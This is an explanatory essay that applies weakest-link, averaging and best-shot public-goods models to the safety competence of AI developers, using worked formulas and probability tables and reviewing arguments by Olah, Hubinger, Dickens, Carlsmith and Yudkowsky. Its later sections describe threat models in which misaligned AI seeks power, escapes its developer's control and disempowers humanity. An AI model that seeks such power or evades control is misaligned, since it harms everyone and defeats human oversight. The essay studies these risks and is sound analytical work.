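# Weakest-link, average and best-shot models of safety competence across AI developers

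## What is a weakest-link, an average or a best-shot rule?

Suppose five companies build artificial intelligence (AI) so powerful that a serious failure could cause a global catastrophe. One company is careless about safety, one is excellent, and the other three fall somewhere between. How safe everyone else is depends on how the companies' efforts combine. If a single badly built system is enough to cause the catastrophe, safety depends mostly on the careless company, and the excellent one's work helps little. If the excellent company can use its AI to protect everyone from the others' failures, the careless one hardly matters. If each company's work adds a little to overall safety or takes a little away, the level of safety is close to the average of the five.

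An aggregation rule is a function that turns the separate competences of all AI developers into one level of safety for the world. A developer here is any organisation that builds advanced AI. Under a weakest-link rule, the world is as safe as its least competent developer makes it. Under a best-shot rule, it is as safe as its most competent developer makes it. Under an averaging rule, safety depends on the mean of all the developers' competences, perhaps with some weighted more than others. The names come from economists, who met the same problem in the 1980s in connection with sea walls and missile defence.

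### Safety as a public good

The rules come from the economics of public goods. A public good is non-rivalrous (one person's use doesn't leave less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from enjoying it). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, sorts goods by these two properties. A cross-border oil reserve has neither. A satellite network can serve many users at once, but its operator can shut people out. Anyone can catch ocean fish, but each catch leaves fewer for others. A stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war have both properties, so they are global public goods.

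Safety from a global catastrophe belongs to this last group. The Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, treats defence against asteroids as a public good. Whoever deflects an asteroid also saves the countries that paid nothing, at no extra cost. The same holds for preventing an AI catastrophe.

Not everything that goes into preventing a catastrophe is a public good. Computing power, research money and skilled people are rivalrous and excludable, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, and a company can keep a testing method secret for a time. Blomquist and colleagues also use "AI safety" to cover biased decisions and breaches of privacy, which may affect only one product or one country. The case for calling safety a *global* public good is much stronger for catastrophes than for these harms. Where safety is a public good, a company has an incentive to free ride, because it funds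 all of its own safety work but receives only a small part of the benefit. How much this reduces its effort depends on the aggregation rule.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

For a long time economists simply added up what each person put in. If n people contribute the amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and X is the amount of the public good that everybody then enjoys, the standard assumption was

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

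Greenhouse gases fit it well. A cut by one country helps, but it is not sufficient if the others go on polluting.

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that addition is only one possibility among many. He put two others beside it. In the weakest-link case the smallest contribution fixes the total:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In the best-shot case the largest one does:

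X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

His example for the minimum was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of sea wall along his own land. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. Any one islander can therefore leave everyone unprotected by building too low. His example for the maximum was missile defence. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile and any of them hits it, the city survives, no matter how widely the others miss.

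The island has a flaw, which Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, noticed. Nothing stops an anxious islander from walling in his own plot. Brooks imagined a square island split between two people. Each has a sea front two sides long, and for the cost of a third side either can run a wall across the middle and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The two then no longer share one level of protection, and the minimum no longer describes their situation. (It is a wasteful way to live. Between them they build five sides of wall, where a joint wall around the coast would take four.)

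The weakest-link rule applies only when nobody can protect themselves from the danger that a weak spot lets in. For AI, this depends on the kind of failure. A bank can often shield itself from a rival's faulty software by not using it. But nobody can shield themselves from a catastrophe that reaches everyone, so the weakest-link rule is a serious candidate for failures of that size.

The same formulas apply to developers, with competences in place of the islanders' contributions. A developer's competence is its ability and willingness to find, apply and check the measures that keep its own AI safe. If the five companies have invented scores of 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9 out of 10, the world's score is 2 under the weakest-link rule, 6 under the average rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

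The sum is 30, and as long as there are five companies, the sum and the average rank possible worlds in the same order. If a sixth company joins with a score of 3, the sum rises to 33 while the average falls from 6 to 5.5. It would be odd for the measure to rise because a mediocre builder of dangerous machines had joined, which is one reason to use averages here rather than sums. Under the other two rules, a newcomer can lower the minimum or raise the maximum, but never the reverse.

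### Between the extremes

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, held that the pure minimum and the pure maximum are uncommon among the problems countries face together, and they worked with softer versions of both. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most at the margin, the second smallest matters next most, and so on up. Their example is pest control, where the farmer who sprays least does the most damage to the common effort, but the others' spraying still helps. Protection against computer viruses on a shared network works similarly. With a better-shot good, the order is reversed, so the largest effort matters most but the second largest still helps. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin each developed a polio vaccine, and the second-best vaccine still did a lot of good.

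Arce and Sandler gave a numerical example in which the benefit depends on who contributes as well as on the total. Each of two players contributes zero, one or two units. In their weaker-link case, one unit from one player and none from the other yields a benefit of 2 (under a strict minimum it would yield nothing). A second unit raises the benefit to 4 if it comes from the idle player, but only to 3 if it comes from the player already contributing. In their better-shot case, the same first unit yields 4, and a second raises the benefit to 6 if it comes from the idle player or to 7 if it comes from the active one.

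Their claim that the softer forms are the common ones rests on plausible examples rather than a count. It is still a useful warning for AI, where people often argue as if safety depended entirely on either the most careless company or the best one.

A single formula covers the whole range. Economists call it the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution", and Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, used a generalised form of it to study voluntary contributions. In its simple form it reads

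X = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The a's are weights, and ρ (rho) sets how far the small or the large contributions dominate. When ρ = 1, the formula gives the sum if every weight is 1 and the average if every weight is 1/n. The result approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as ρ grows towards plus infinity.

The reason lies in what powers do to unequal numbers. Take ρ = −20. The careless company's term is 2 to the power −20 and the next company's is 5 to the power −20. Both are tiny, but the careless company's is about 91 million times larger, so it makes up practically the whole sum, and undoing the power at the end gives back something close to 2. Large positive powers do the same for the biggest number. For the five invented scores, with equal weights of one fifth, the formula gives these levels:

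| ρ | Safety of the world |
| --- | --- |
| towards −∞ | 2 (the minimum) |
| −20 | 2.17 |
| −5 | 2.75 |
| −1 | 4.53 |
| 1 | 6 (the average) |
| 5 | 7.29 |
| 20 | 8.34 |
| towards +∞ | 9 (the maximum) |

Values of ρ below 1 give weaker-link goods and values above 1 give better-shot goods. When ρ = −1, one more point of competence at the careless company raises the world's safety by 0.81, while one more at the excellent company raises it by 0.05. When ρ = 1, an extra point at either company adds 0.2. When ρ = 5, an extra point adds less than 0.01 at the careless company and 0.51 at the excellent one.

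The weaker-link range divides at ρ = 0. When ρ is negative, a single contribution of zero makes the total zero, whatever everyone else does. Cornes and Hartley build this into their definition. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the others' contributions still count. If the careless company's score drops from 2 to 0 and ρ is one half, the world's score is still about 4.4. So "the weakest matters most" can describe a world in which one hopeless developer reduces the total to zero, or one in which that developer only lowers the total more than any other does. Anyone who relies on the phrase in an argument about AI has to say which they mean.

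In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to a diagram in the original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) gave a rule for cases between the sum and the minimum. The rule ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, gives each rank a weight and adds up the weighted contributions. If all the weights are 1, the result is the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is the minimum. Weights that decline from the smallest contribution to the largest give the cases between. For instance, if the careless company has half the weight and the others have 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent in rising order of competence, the result for the world is 4.15.

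That is close to the CES result for ρ = −1, but the two formulas differ more in bad cases. If the careless company's score falls to 0, the ranked formula drops by one point, to 3.15, while the CES formula drops to zero. The ranked formula is easier to explain and debate because its weights are percentages, but the CES formula better reflects the idea that other companies' competence can't make up for some failures.

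### Competence, capability and difficulty

A developer's capability is what its AI systems can do. This differs from safety competence, since a company can buy computing power, train a very strong model and then test it too little. The two are easy to confuse because the companies with the strongest systems also tend to have the most money and researchers. Competence here also includes willingness, so a company that knows exactly how to check its systems but skips the checks to launch a month earlier has low competence.

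How closely safety competence and capability go together depends on the kind of safety work. Blomquist and colleagues list some work that a developer can separate from making AI stronger, such as monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. A company well behind the leaders can be very good at all of these. They also list work that is hard to separate from capability. Research on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers intend) may require an understanding of the most advanced systems, and methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check may make the AI itself more capable. They call this the "safety-capability paradox".

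The entangled kind gives a leading developer some advantage in competence, because that developer has the most advanced systems to study. But the developer may not use this advantage, and the separable kind leaves plenty of room for a less capable rival to do better. The most capable developer may therefore not be the most competent one. Of the five developers in the example, the one that scores 9 could have the third-best AI.

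"Alignment difficulty" is the level of competence a developer needs for its advanced AI to be safe. If the difficulty is 4 on the invented scale, four of the five companies build safe AI. If it is 8.5, only one does. Nobody knows the true value, and a single number is a simplification, since a developer might be strong at testing and weak at security.

The weakest-link rule applies only to developers above the dangerous-capability threshold, the capability above which a developer's failure could cause a catastrophe. A small firm with no safety staff and a weak chatbot can cause harm, but not a catastrophe. The floor is the competence of the least competent developer above the threshold. If the careless company's systems are still below it, the floor in the example is 5, not 2. The floor falls to 2 when those systems cross the threshold, even though no company has become more careless. The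 top is the competence of the most competent developer, however capable its AI is. This definition leaves open whether a developer with high competence and middling AI could protect anyone else.

Another possibility is the first-finisher rule, under which the first developer to build decisive AI settles the outcome for everyone. Only that developer's competence then counts, whether it is the lowest, the highest or somewhere in between. No value of ρ can reproduce this rule, because it selects a developer by its place in a race, not by its level of competence.

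### How the three types carry over to AI safety

Blomquist and colleagues apply Hirshleifer's distinction to AI policy, assigning each type to a different part of the work. They assign aggregate effort, their name for the sum, to drawing up shared standards for assessing safety. They compare this to controlling CFCs, the aerosol chemicals, which needed both the countries that made them and those that used them. They see a risk of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules.

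The weakest-link rule applies to unsafe development anywhere. It calls for basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI, much as disease control needs surveillance everywhere because outbreaks can cross borders. The best-shot rule applies to research breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) or techniques that keep a system reliable under unusual conditions. It favours concentrating resources on a few central technical problems, provided that the solutions can then spread across the world.

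This is a list, not a model. It takes up about half a page of the report, contains no formula or measure of competence, and leaves open which type governs the risk of catastrophe. The report sensibly advises choosing and combining the approaches in light of technical and political realities, but this advice doesn't help when funding one approach leaves less money for another.

The list also covers the parts of safety work, whereas the five-company question is about the outcome, and a best-shot good at one stage can contribute to a weakest-link good at the next. Suppose the excellent company discovers and publishes a method that would raise any developer who used it to a score of 9. The research is a best-shot good, because only one laboratory needs to discover the method. But if the careless company ignores the method, it still scores 2, and if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe,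 the world is no safer than before.

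## At a given alignment difficulty, whose competence decides the outcome?

How much any developer's competence matters depends on alignment difficulty as well as on the aggregation rule. For example, a competence score of 2 is a danger only if building safe AI requires more than 2. A small model shows how difficulty and the rule interact. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured competence and difficulty on a common scale, so only the pattern applies to real developers.

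### Five developers and one threshold

Suppose five developers are above the dangerous-capability threshold, this time with competences of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The world is safe if the aggregate of their scores reaches the alignment difficulty d, and unsafe otherwise. It is therefore safe up to a difficulty of 2 (the minimum) under the weakest-link rule, 5.2 (the mean) under the averaging rule and 9 (the maximum) under the best-shot rule.

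The table shows how many extra points of competence would make the world safe at each of four difficulty levels, if each point went where it helped most.

| Difficulty d | Weakest-link | Averaging | Best-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 24 | 1 |

At d = 7, four of the five developers fall short, by 5, 3, 2 and 1 points. Under the weakest-link rule, all four must reach 7. Under the averaging rule, the five scores must total 35, but they total 26. Under the best-shot rule, the developer with a 9 is already good enough. The weakest-link and averaging rules require the same improvement at d = 10 only because 10 is the top of the scale, so a mean of 10 requires every developer to score 10.

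At d = 1 the rule makes no difference. At d = 4 only the weakest-link world is unsafe, and two more points of competence at a single developer would make it safe. At d = 10 one more point would make the best-shot world safe, while the other two worlds need almost twice the competence they have.

The cost of progress also changes along the way. Under the weakest-link rule, raising the floor from 2 to 4 takes one point per level, because only one developer lags behind. From 4 to 5 two developers have to rise together, from 5 to 6 three, from 6 to 9 four, and for the last level all five. Under the averaging rule each level costs five points, wherever they go, and under the best-shot rule each level costs one. (A point need not cost the same everywhere. Moving from 2 to 3 might mean hiring a testing team, and moving from 9 to 10 might take a scientific breakthrough.)

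Suppose every developer improves by one point, perhaps because a regulator sets a common standard or a good method spreads. The scores become 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10. The improvement changes the outcome only if d lies between the old aggregate and the new one, which is between 2 and 3 under the weakest-link rule, between 5.2 and 6.2 under the averaging rule, and between 9 and 10 under the best-shot rule. At any other difficulty, the world was already safe or remains unsafe. A bigger improvement raises the upper end of each range but not the lower end.

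Competence thus decides the outcome in a low band of difficulty under the weakest-link rule and in a high band under the best-shot rule. The natural assumption that safety work matters less when alignment is easy holds under the best-shot rule, where at d = 4 the leading developer has five points more competence than it needs. It fails under the weakest-link rule, where a modest effort can prevent catastrophe if alignment is easy but not if it is hard, because raising the lowest competence from 2 to 4 does nothing when safe AI requires an 8.

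### From thresholds to probabilities

A sharp threshold leaves out chance. A developer with a competence of 6 can fail at a difficulty of 5 because it missed a bug during a bad week, and a developer with a competence of 4 can succeed by luck. A more realistic model gives each developer a probability q of making its AI safe, which rises with the developer's competence and falls as the difficulty d rises.

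Suppose to begin with that there are n developers, that q is the same for all of them, and that they succeed or fail independently. Under the weakest-link rule the world is safe only if every developer succeeds, which has probability

q × q × … × q = qⁿ

Under the best-shot rule one success is enough. All n developers fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the world is safe with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

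The natural measure for the averaging rule is the expected share of developers that succeed, which is q. Its column in the table below, which assumes five developers, therefore shows a level of safety, while the other two columns show the chance of survival.

| q | Weakest-link | Averaging | Best-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.9 | 0.99999 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.41 |

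If five developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of a good outcome is only 59 per cent in a weakest-link world, where all of them must succeed. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of a good outcome is still 41 per cent in a best-shot world, where one success is enough. We can infer little about the outcome from a claim that AI companies will "probably" solve alignment, or probably won't, unless we know how many companies it covers and which rule applies.

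The value of a broad improvement follows from the same formulas. Raise every developer's q by a small amount. Under the weakest-link rule, one developer's extra chance of success makes a difference only if the other n − 1 developers all succeed, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹. There are n developers improving at once, so the world's safety rises by

n·qⁿ⁻¹

for each unit of q. Under the best-shot rule, one developer's extra chance makes a difference only if all the others fail, so the gain is

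n·(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

Under the averaging rule, the gain is 1 for every q. With five developers at q = 0.9, the weakest-link gain is 3.28 and the best-shot gain is 0.0005. Raising every developer's q by one percentage point therefore adds about 3.3 percentage points to the world's chance of safety under the weakest-link rule and almost nothing under the best-shot rule. At q = 0.1, the two gains are reversed. At q = 0.5, both are 0.31, less than a third of the averaging gain, because the weakest-link world is almost certainly unsafe and the best-shot world is almost certainly safe.

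Taken literally, the formulas put the peak for the weakest-link rule at q = 1 and the peak for the best-shot rule at q = 0. But nobody can improve on a certainty, and a percentage point of q is probably harder to gain at 98 per cent than at 50. An S-shaped curve deals with this. Write c for a developer's competence and let

q = 1 / (1 + e^(d − c))

where e is about 2.718. A developer whose competence equals the difficulty then succeeds half the time, one that is a point above it succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and one that is two points above it 88 per cent. The gain from one more small step of *competence* for everybody becomes n·qⁿ·(1 − q) under the weakest-link rule, which is largest at q = n/(n + 1). Under the best-shot rule the gain is n·q·(1 − q)ⁿ, which is largest at q = 1/(n + 1). For five developers the peaks lie at 0.83 and 0.17.

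If n developers are equally competent, broad improvement is worth most at a difficulty ln n points (the natural logarithm of n) below their competence under the weakest-link rule, and the same distance above it under the best-shot rule. If five developers all score 6, the peak is at a difficulty of 4.4 under the weakest-link rule, 6 under the averaging rule and 7.6 under the best-shot rule. With twenty developers, the weakest-link peak moves to 3 and the best-shot peak to 9. The figures depend on the curve, but their order is the same for any curve that is steepest at a single point in the middle and flattens towards both ends.

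### Which developer to improve

Real developers differ, so each needs its own q. The weakest-link formula becomes the product of all the developers' q values, and the best-shot formula becomes 1 minus the product of their chances of failure. The table below uses the S-shaped curve to give q for five developers with scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 when d = 4. With these developers, the world's chance of safety is 4 per cent under the weakest-link model and 99.99 per cent under the best-shot model. The last two columns show how many percentage points the world's chance of safety rises when one developer's q rises by one percentage point.

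| Competence | q at d = 4 | Weakest-link gain | Best-shot gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.076 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.052 | 0.0004 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.043 | 0.0008 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.038 | 0.014 |

The same improvement does eight times as much good at the worst developer as at the best under the weakest-link rule, and over a hundred times as much good at the best developer as at the worst under the best-shot rule. At this level of difficulty, though, a good outcome is already likely under the best-shot rule without the improvement.

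Engineers have long known the same result for machines. A series system works only if every part works, while a parallel system, such as a hospital's set of backup generators, works if any part does. In 1969 the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed measuring a part's importance by how fast the system's reliability changes with the part's. Rausand explains in the lecture slides *Component Importance* that this measure equals the probability that the part is critical, meaning that the system works if the part works and fails if it fails. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer is critical when all the others succeed. This is most likely for the worst developer, because the others are then the four better ones. Under the best-shot rule, a developer is critical when all the others fail, which is most likely for the best developer.

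Rausand proves the ranking for two parts. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) extends it to larger systems in which one part is in series or in parallel with the rest. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) works through an example with three parts in series and an overall reliability of about 0.90, where the least reliable part again matters most. Given the S-shaped curve, a small increase in competence, like a small increase in q, helps most when it goes to the worst developer under the weakest-link rule and to the best developer under the best-shot rule.

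All this concerns small improvements. Rausand also considers replacing a part with a perfect one. In a series system it is still best to replace the weakest part. In a parallel system the choice makes no difference, because one perfect part makes the whole system perfect. An improvement between these two sizes can reverse the advice to help the best developer in a best-shot world. Suppose d = 7, so that the best developer succeeds with probability 0.88, the worst with probability below 0.01, and a best-shot world is safe with probability 0.93. A method that brings any one developer up to 0.95 would raise the world's probability of safety to 0.970 if given to the best developer, but to 0.996 if given to the worst, because the world would then have two strong developers instead of one slightly stronger one.

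Under a best-shot rule, the advice to back the best developer holds for research that goes slightly beyond what anyone can do now, but not for a finished method that others only need to adopt. Still, transforming the worst developer would take far more work than slightly improving the best, and a careless developer may refuse the method.

Losing a developer has the opposite pattern of effects from perfecting one. Under the weakest-link rule, the certain failure of any developer, best or worst, reduces safety to zero. Under the best-shot rule at d = 7, the certain failure of the best developer cuts the world's safety from 0.93 to 0.39, while that of the worst leaves it practically unchanged. A best-shot world can therefore be fragile if its safety depends on one organisation, even when the overall probability of safety is high.

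### More developers, and failures in common

New companies keep entering the field, and whether that improves the outcome depends on the rule. The next table varies the number of developers while holding each one's q fixed, so it ignores any effect a newcomer has on how carefully the others work.

| Number of developers | Weakest-link, q = 0.9 | Best-shot, q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
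| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Under the averaging rule, the result stays at q however many developers there are. Under the weakest-link rule, each extra developer adds a chance of disaster, so every developer needs a higher q to keep the world equally safe. To keep the world's safety at 0.9, a lone developer needs a q of 0.9, each of five needs 0.979 and each of twenty needs 0.995. While failures are rare, the total risk is roughly the number of developers times the risk from each. Under the best-shot rule, each extra developer is another chance to succeed, so twenty developers can reach 0.9 with a q of only 0.11 each.

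Unequal newcomers strengthen the effect. If competences are drawn at random between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, five developers have an expected minimum of 1.7 and an expected maximum of 8.3. With twenty developers, these become 0.5 and 9.5, while the expected mean remains 5. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same reasoning about extremes to computer systems that many people maintain, though in its model people also choose how hard to work. As more people join, with costs of effort that vary at random, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable because its reliability depends on the person with the highest cost. A system in which efforts add up becomes more reliable, since the person with the lowest cost determines the outcome.

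The calculations so far assume independence. If instead all the developers succeed or fail together, with probability q of success, then "everyone succeeds" and "at least one succeeds" are the same event, so every rule gives q. At q = 0.9 that raises weakest-link safety from 0.59 to 0.9, and at q = 0.1 it lowers best-shot safety from 0.41 to 0.1. Correlation helps under the weakest-link rule because failures fall in the same cases, leaving more cases with none, but it hurts under the best-shot rule because developers that fail together can't make up for each other's failures. If the developers succeed or fail together half the time and are independent the other half, the results lie midway, at 0.75 and 0.25. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so some correlation is likely, and the second strong developer in the earlier example would add less than it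 seemed to if both relied on the same method. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's formula doesn't hold when one cause can break several parts.

### Easy, intermediate and hard alignment

The value of d is one of the main disagreements in AI safety. The best-known picture of the range of opinion is a graph that Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted in 2023. Its scale of difficulty runs from trivial to impossible, with three labels in between: building the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and solving P versus NP (an open problem in mathematics and computer science).

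Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides a similar spectrum into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem has no solution, and people must not build very advanced AI. Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. It considers the stakes of its work much lower in the optimistic one, because catastrophic failures are unlikely there.

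The optimistic scenario claims that known techniques suffice and that the risk of catastrophe is very small. Whether the second claim follows from the first depends on the aggregation rule. Under the best-shot rule, it follows if at least one capable developer uses the techniques properly. Under the weakest-link rule, it follows only if every developer does. If five developers each use them properly with probability 0.9, independently of one another, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one does not.

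Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), which expands Olah's scale, comes close to this point. At the easy end, the main worries are unusually reckless actors, misuse, and institutions that fail at technically easy problems. Recklessness and institutional failure are failures of competence at a low d. (Misuse is a separate matter, since a safe system can still serve a bad purpose.) At the lowest level, systems behave well by default. Higher levels require human feedback, then methods for supervising AI on tasks people can't check, and eventually an entirely new kind of AI, until alignment becomes impossible. The levels only rank difficulty, and Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, so they don't translate into the points of the five-developer model.

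Olah's labels also differ slightly from d, because they suggest how much work the whole problem takes, while d is the level each developer has to reach. The two can diverge because one group can use another's discoveries. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, gives rough figures for the total work, based on order-of-magnitude estimates by AI chatbots, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. Making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo.

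In the steam-engine estimate, early inventors' work on safety valves and pressure control comes to a few hundred person-years at most, while boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000, or about two thirds of the total. If those proportions are roughly right, most of the work was checking individual boilers after people knew in principle how to make them safe. This suggests that when a safety problem is fairly easy, applying the solution can take far more effort than discovering it. It isn't evidence for a weakest-link rule, because a bursting boiler killed people nearby rather than everyone in the world.

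The model can keep the two apart. Let each of five developers discover the necessary method with probability r, and let any discovery reach all of them. Each then applies it properly with probability a. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the world is safe with probability

(1 − (1 − r)⁵) × a⁵

With r = 0.5 and a = 0.9, safety is 0.57, and nearly all the risk comes from application. If discovery is much harder and r falls to 0.1, safety drops to 0.24 and discovery becomes the larger obstacle. "Hard alignment" usually refers to a low r, but a low a is just as dangerous and can occur even when the scientific problem is easy.

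This distinction helps with a dispute over the steam-engine label. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, the world is at the trivial or steam-engine end of Olah's scale. He expects "we" to manage in that case. He worries that an Apollo-sized problem is still quite possible, because people can still check today's systems directly and the misbehaviour found so far has been easy to spot.

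*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (Dickens, 2026) replies that even the easy case is likely to be fatal. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and others improved it over the following decades. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam vehicle in 1769, he left out the brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. A developer of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) might likewise overlook something that only the last step requires, and would not survive to add it later.

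Dickens describes two ways this could happen. In the first, a careful developer aligns a system just below the dangerous level and then scales it up. The old techniques fail in ways that a little tinkering would have fixed, but with the new system there is no time for it. In the second, the developer knows how to do the work but skips it because it fears a competitor or wants power.

Only the second story is an argument about easy alignment. If the last step allows a single attempt, it requires much more competence than a steam engine did, so the first story has a high d even though it is labeled as modest difficulty. Several people made this objection in the LessWrong discussion of the essay. One thought that a charitable reading of Olah's graph already counts this kind of difficulty. Another thought that developers in the steam-engine world don't have to succeed at the first try. A third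 read the axis as something like total person-hours, however people spend them, in which case Dickens's story could still happen at the steam-engine mark. The graph is too informal to show which reading is right.

In the second story, d is low but the developer still fails, because it lacks the competence or the willingness to do the work. Whether that failure is fatal depends on the rule. Dickens writes about the leading developer and grants that the danger would be lower if a safety-conscious developer finished first, so he is using the first-finisher rule. Under the weakest-link rule, any of the five developers could cause the catastrophe. It becomes "likely", in Dickens's word, once each developer has more than a 13 per cent chance of skipping or botching the easy work, because the world's chance of safety then falls below one half. Under the best-shot rule, all five would have to skip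 or botch it. Hubinger could be right to be confident about his own company and Dickens's conclusion could still hold, if the "we" that has to succeed includes every developer above the threshold.

Dickens is less pessimistic about the case where alignment is easy and the techniques also work on superintelligence, putting the chance of extinction at an off-the-cuff 10 per cent. Under a weakest-link rule, five developers would produce that figure if each had an independent chance of failure of only about 2 per cent.

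In a comment on Dickens's essay, Seth Herd suggested that optimists often ask whether people *could* solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether they *will*. The first question is roughly about the most that any developer can do, while the answer to the second also depends on everyone whose failure counts and on the ordinary mistakes capable organisations make. Two people can therefore agree about d and every developer's score but disagree about the outcome.

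At the impossible end of the scale, q is zero for everyone, and no amount of competence at building AI helps under any rule. No developer can safely cross the threshold, so the outcome depends on whether developers can recognise the situation and stop. The rules differ when success is just barely possible. With five developers and a q of 0.01, the chance of success is about 5 per cent under the best-shot rule and one in ten billion under the weakest-link rule.

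Nobody knows d, and that uncertainty changes the results. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with q = 0.9 for all five developers, or hard, with q = 0.1. Each developer's overall chance of success is 0.5, but the world's chance of safety has to be calculated separately for each case and then averaged. The average is 0.30 under the weakest-link rule and 0.70 under the best-shot rule, compared with 0.03 and 0.97 for a flat q of 0.5. Almost all of the chance of safety under the weakest-link rule comes from the easy case, while almost all of the risk under the best-shot rule comes from the hard one. The averages differ from the flat-q results because all five developers face the same unknown difficulty, which is another form of correlation.

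The difficulty may also rise over time. Martin judged in 2023 that current models needed only the techniques of levels 2 and 3, which developers already had, and warned that the next generation might need level 5. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that developers are still working "on easy mode", because their models aren't really superhuman yet. If d rises with capability while the five competences don't change, a weakest-link world becomes unsafe first, when d passes 2. The developers with scores of 6 and 9 may notice nothing wrong with their own systems at that point.

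## When is one careless developer enough to cause a catastrophe?

The argument that one careless developer can bring about a catastrophe has four premises:

1. Several developers have AI above the dangerous-capability threshold.
2. At least one of them is less competent than the alignment difficulty requires.
3. A single AI system outside its developer's control can do irreversible harm to the whole world.
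4. Nobody can stop that system in time.

Premises 3 and 4 together make up the weakest-link rule, and premises 1 and 2 add that the weakest developer isn't good enough. Some people accept the rule but still expect a good outcome because they trust every developer above the threshold. Others expect some developer to fail but reject the rule because they think the rest of the world would cope.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, separated these questions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). One premise is that some misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their developers didn't intend) will seek power over people in high-impact ways. Another is that this problem will grow until humanity has lost all power. He gave six premises rough probabilities and estimated about a 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 per cent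 in 2022. A serious failure somewhere is at least as likely as one that ends in catastrophe, and may be far more likely if people can usually contain the damage.

### Why a cautious leader may not help

The best-known version of the argument is *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which publishes it in revised form. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at practically any mental task. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. If all the big companies hold back together, they gain time, but he thinks the danger returns unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

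Yudkowsky argues against several popular safety proposals on the grounds that less careful developers will soon catch up. He writes that a company does nothing to prevent a catastrophe by building only weak, harmless AI, because a less careful competitor will catch up six months later. His usual example of such a competitor was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders openly dismissed worries about AGI. Tools for reading an AI's inner workings have the same problem. If Google DeepMind used one to discover that a model was planning to kill people, and refused to run it, someone else could still build and run a similar model two years later. Yudkowsky concludes that the leading developer would have to use its own AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one.

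MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) sums up its position as "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It argues that cautious projects may halt voluntarily while incautious ones carry on. MIRI therefore considers oversight by the United States and a few close allies insufficient and calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

That is only partly a weakest-link argument, because MIRI also believes that no developer knows how to align a superintelligence. In the model, this puts the difficulty above every developer's score, so every rule predicts disaster once they build. The weakest-link rule matters to MIRI's case because it applies to the decision not to build. If nobody can build superintelligence safely, the competence that counts is the willingness to stop, and every developer needs it because one that carries on is enough to cause a catastrophe.

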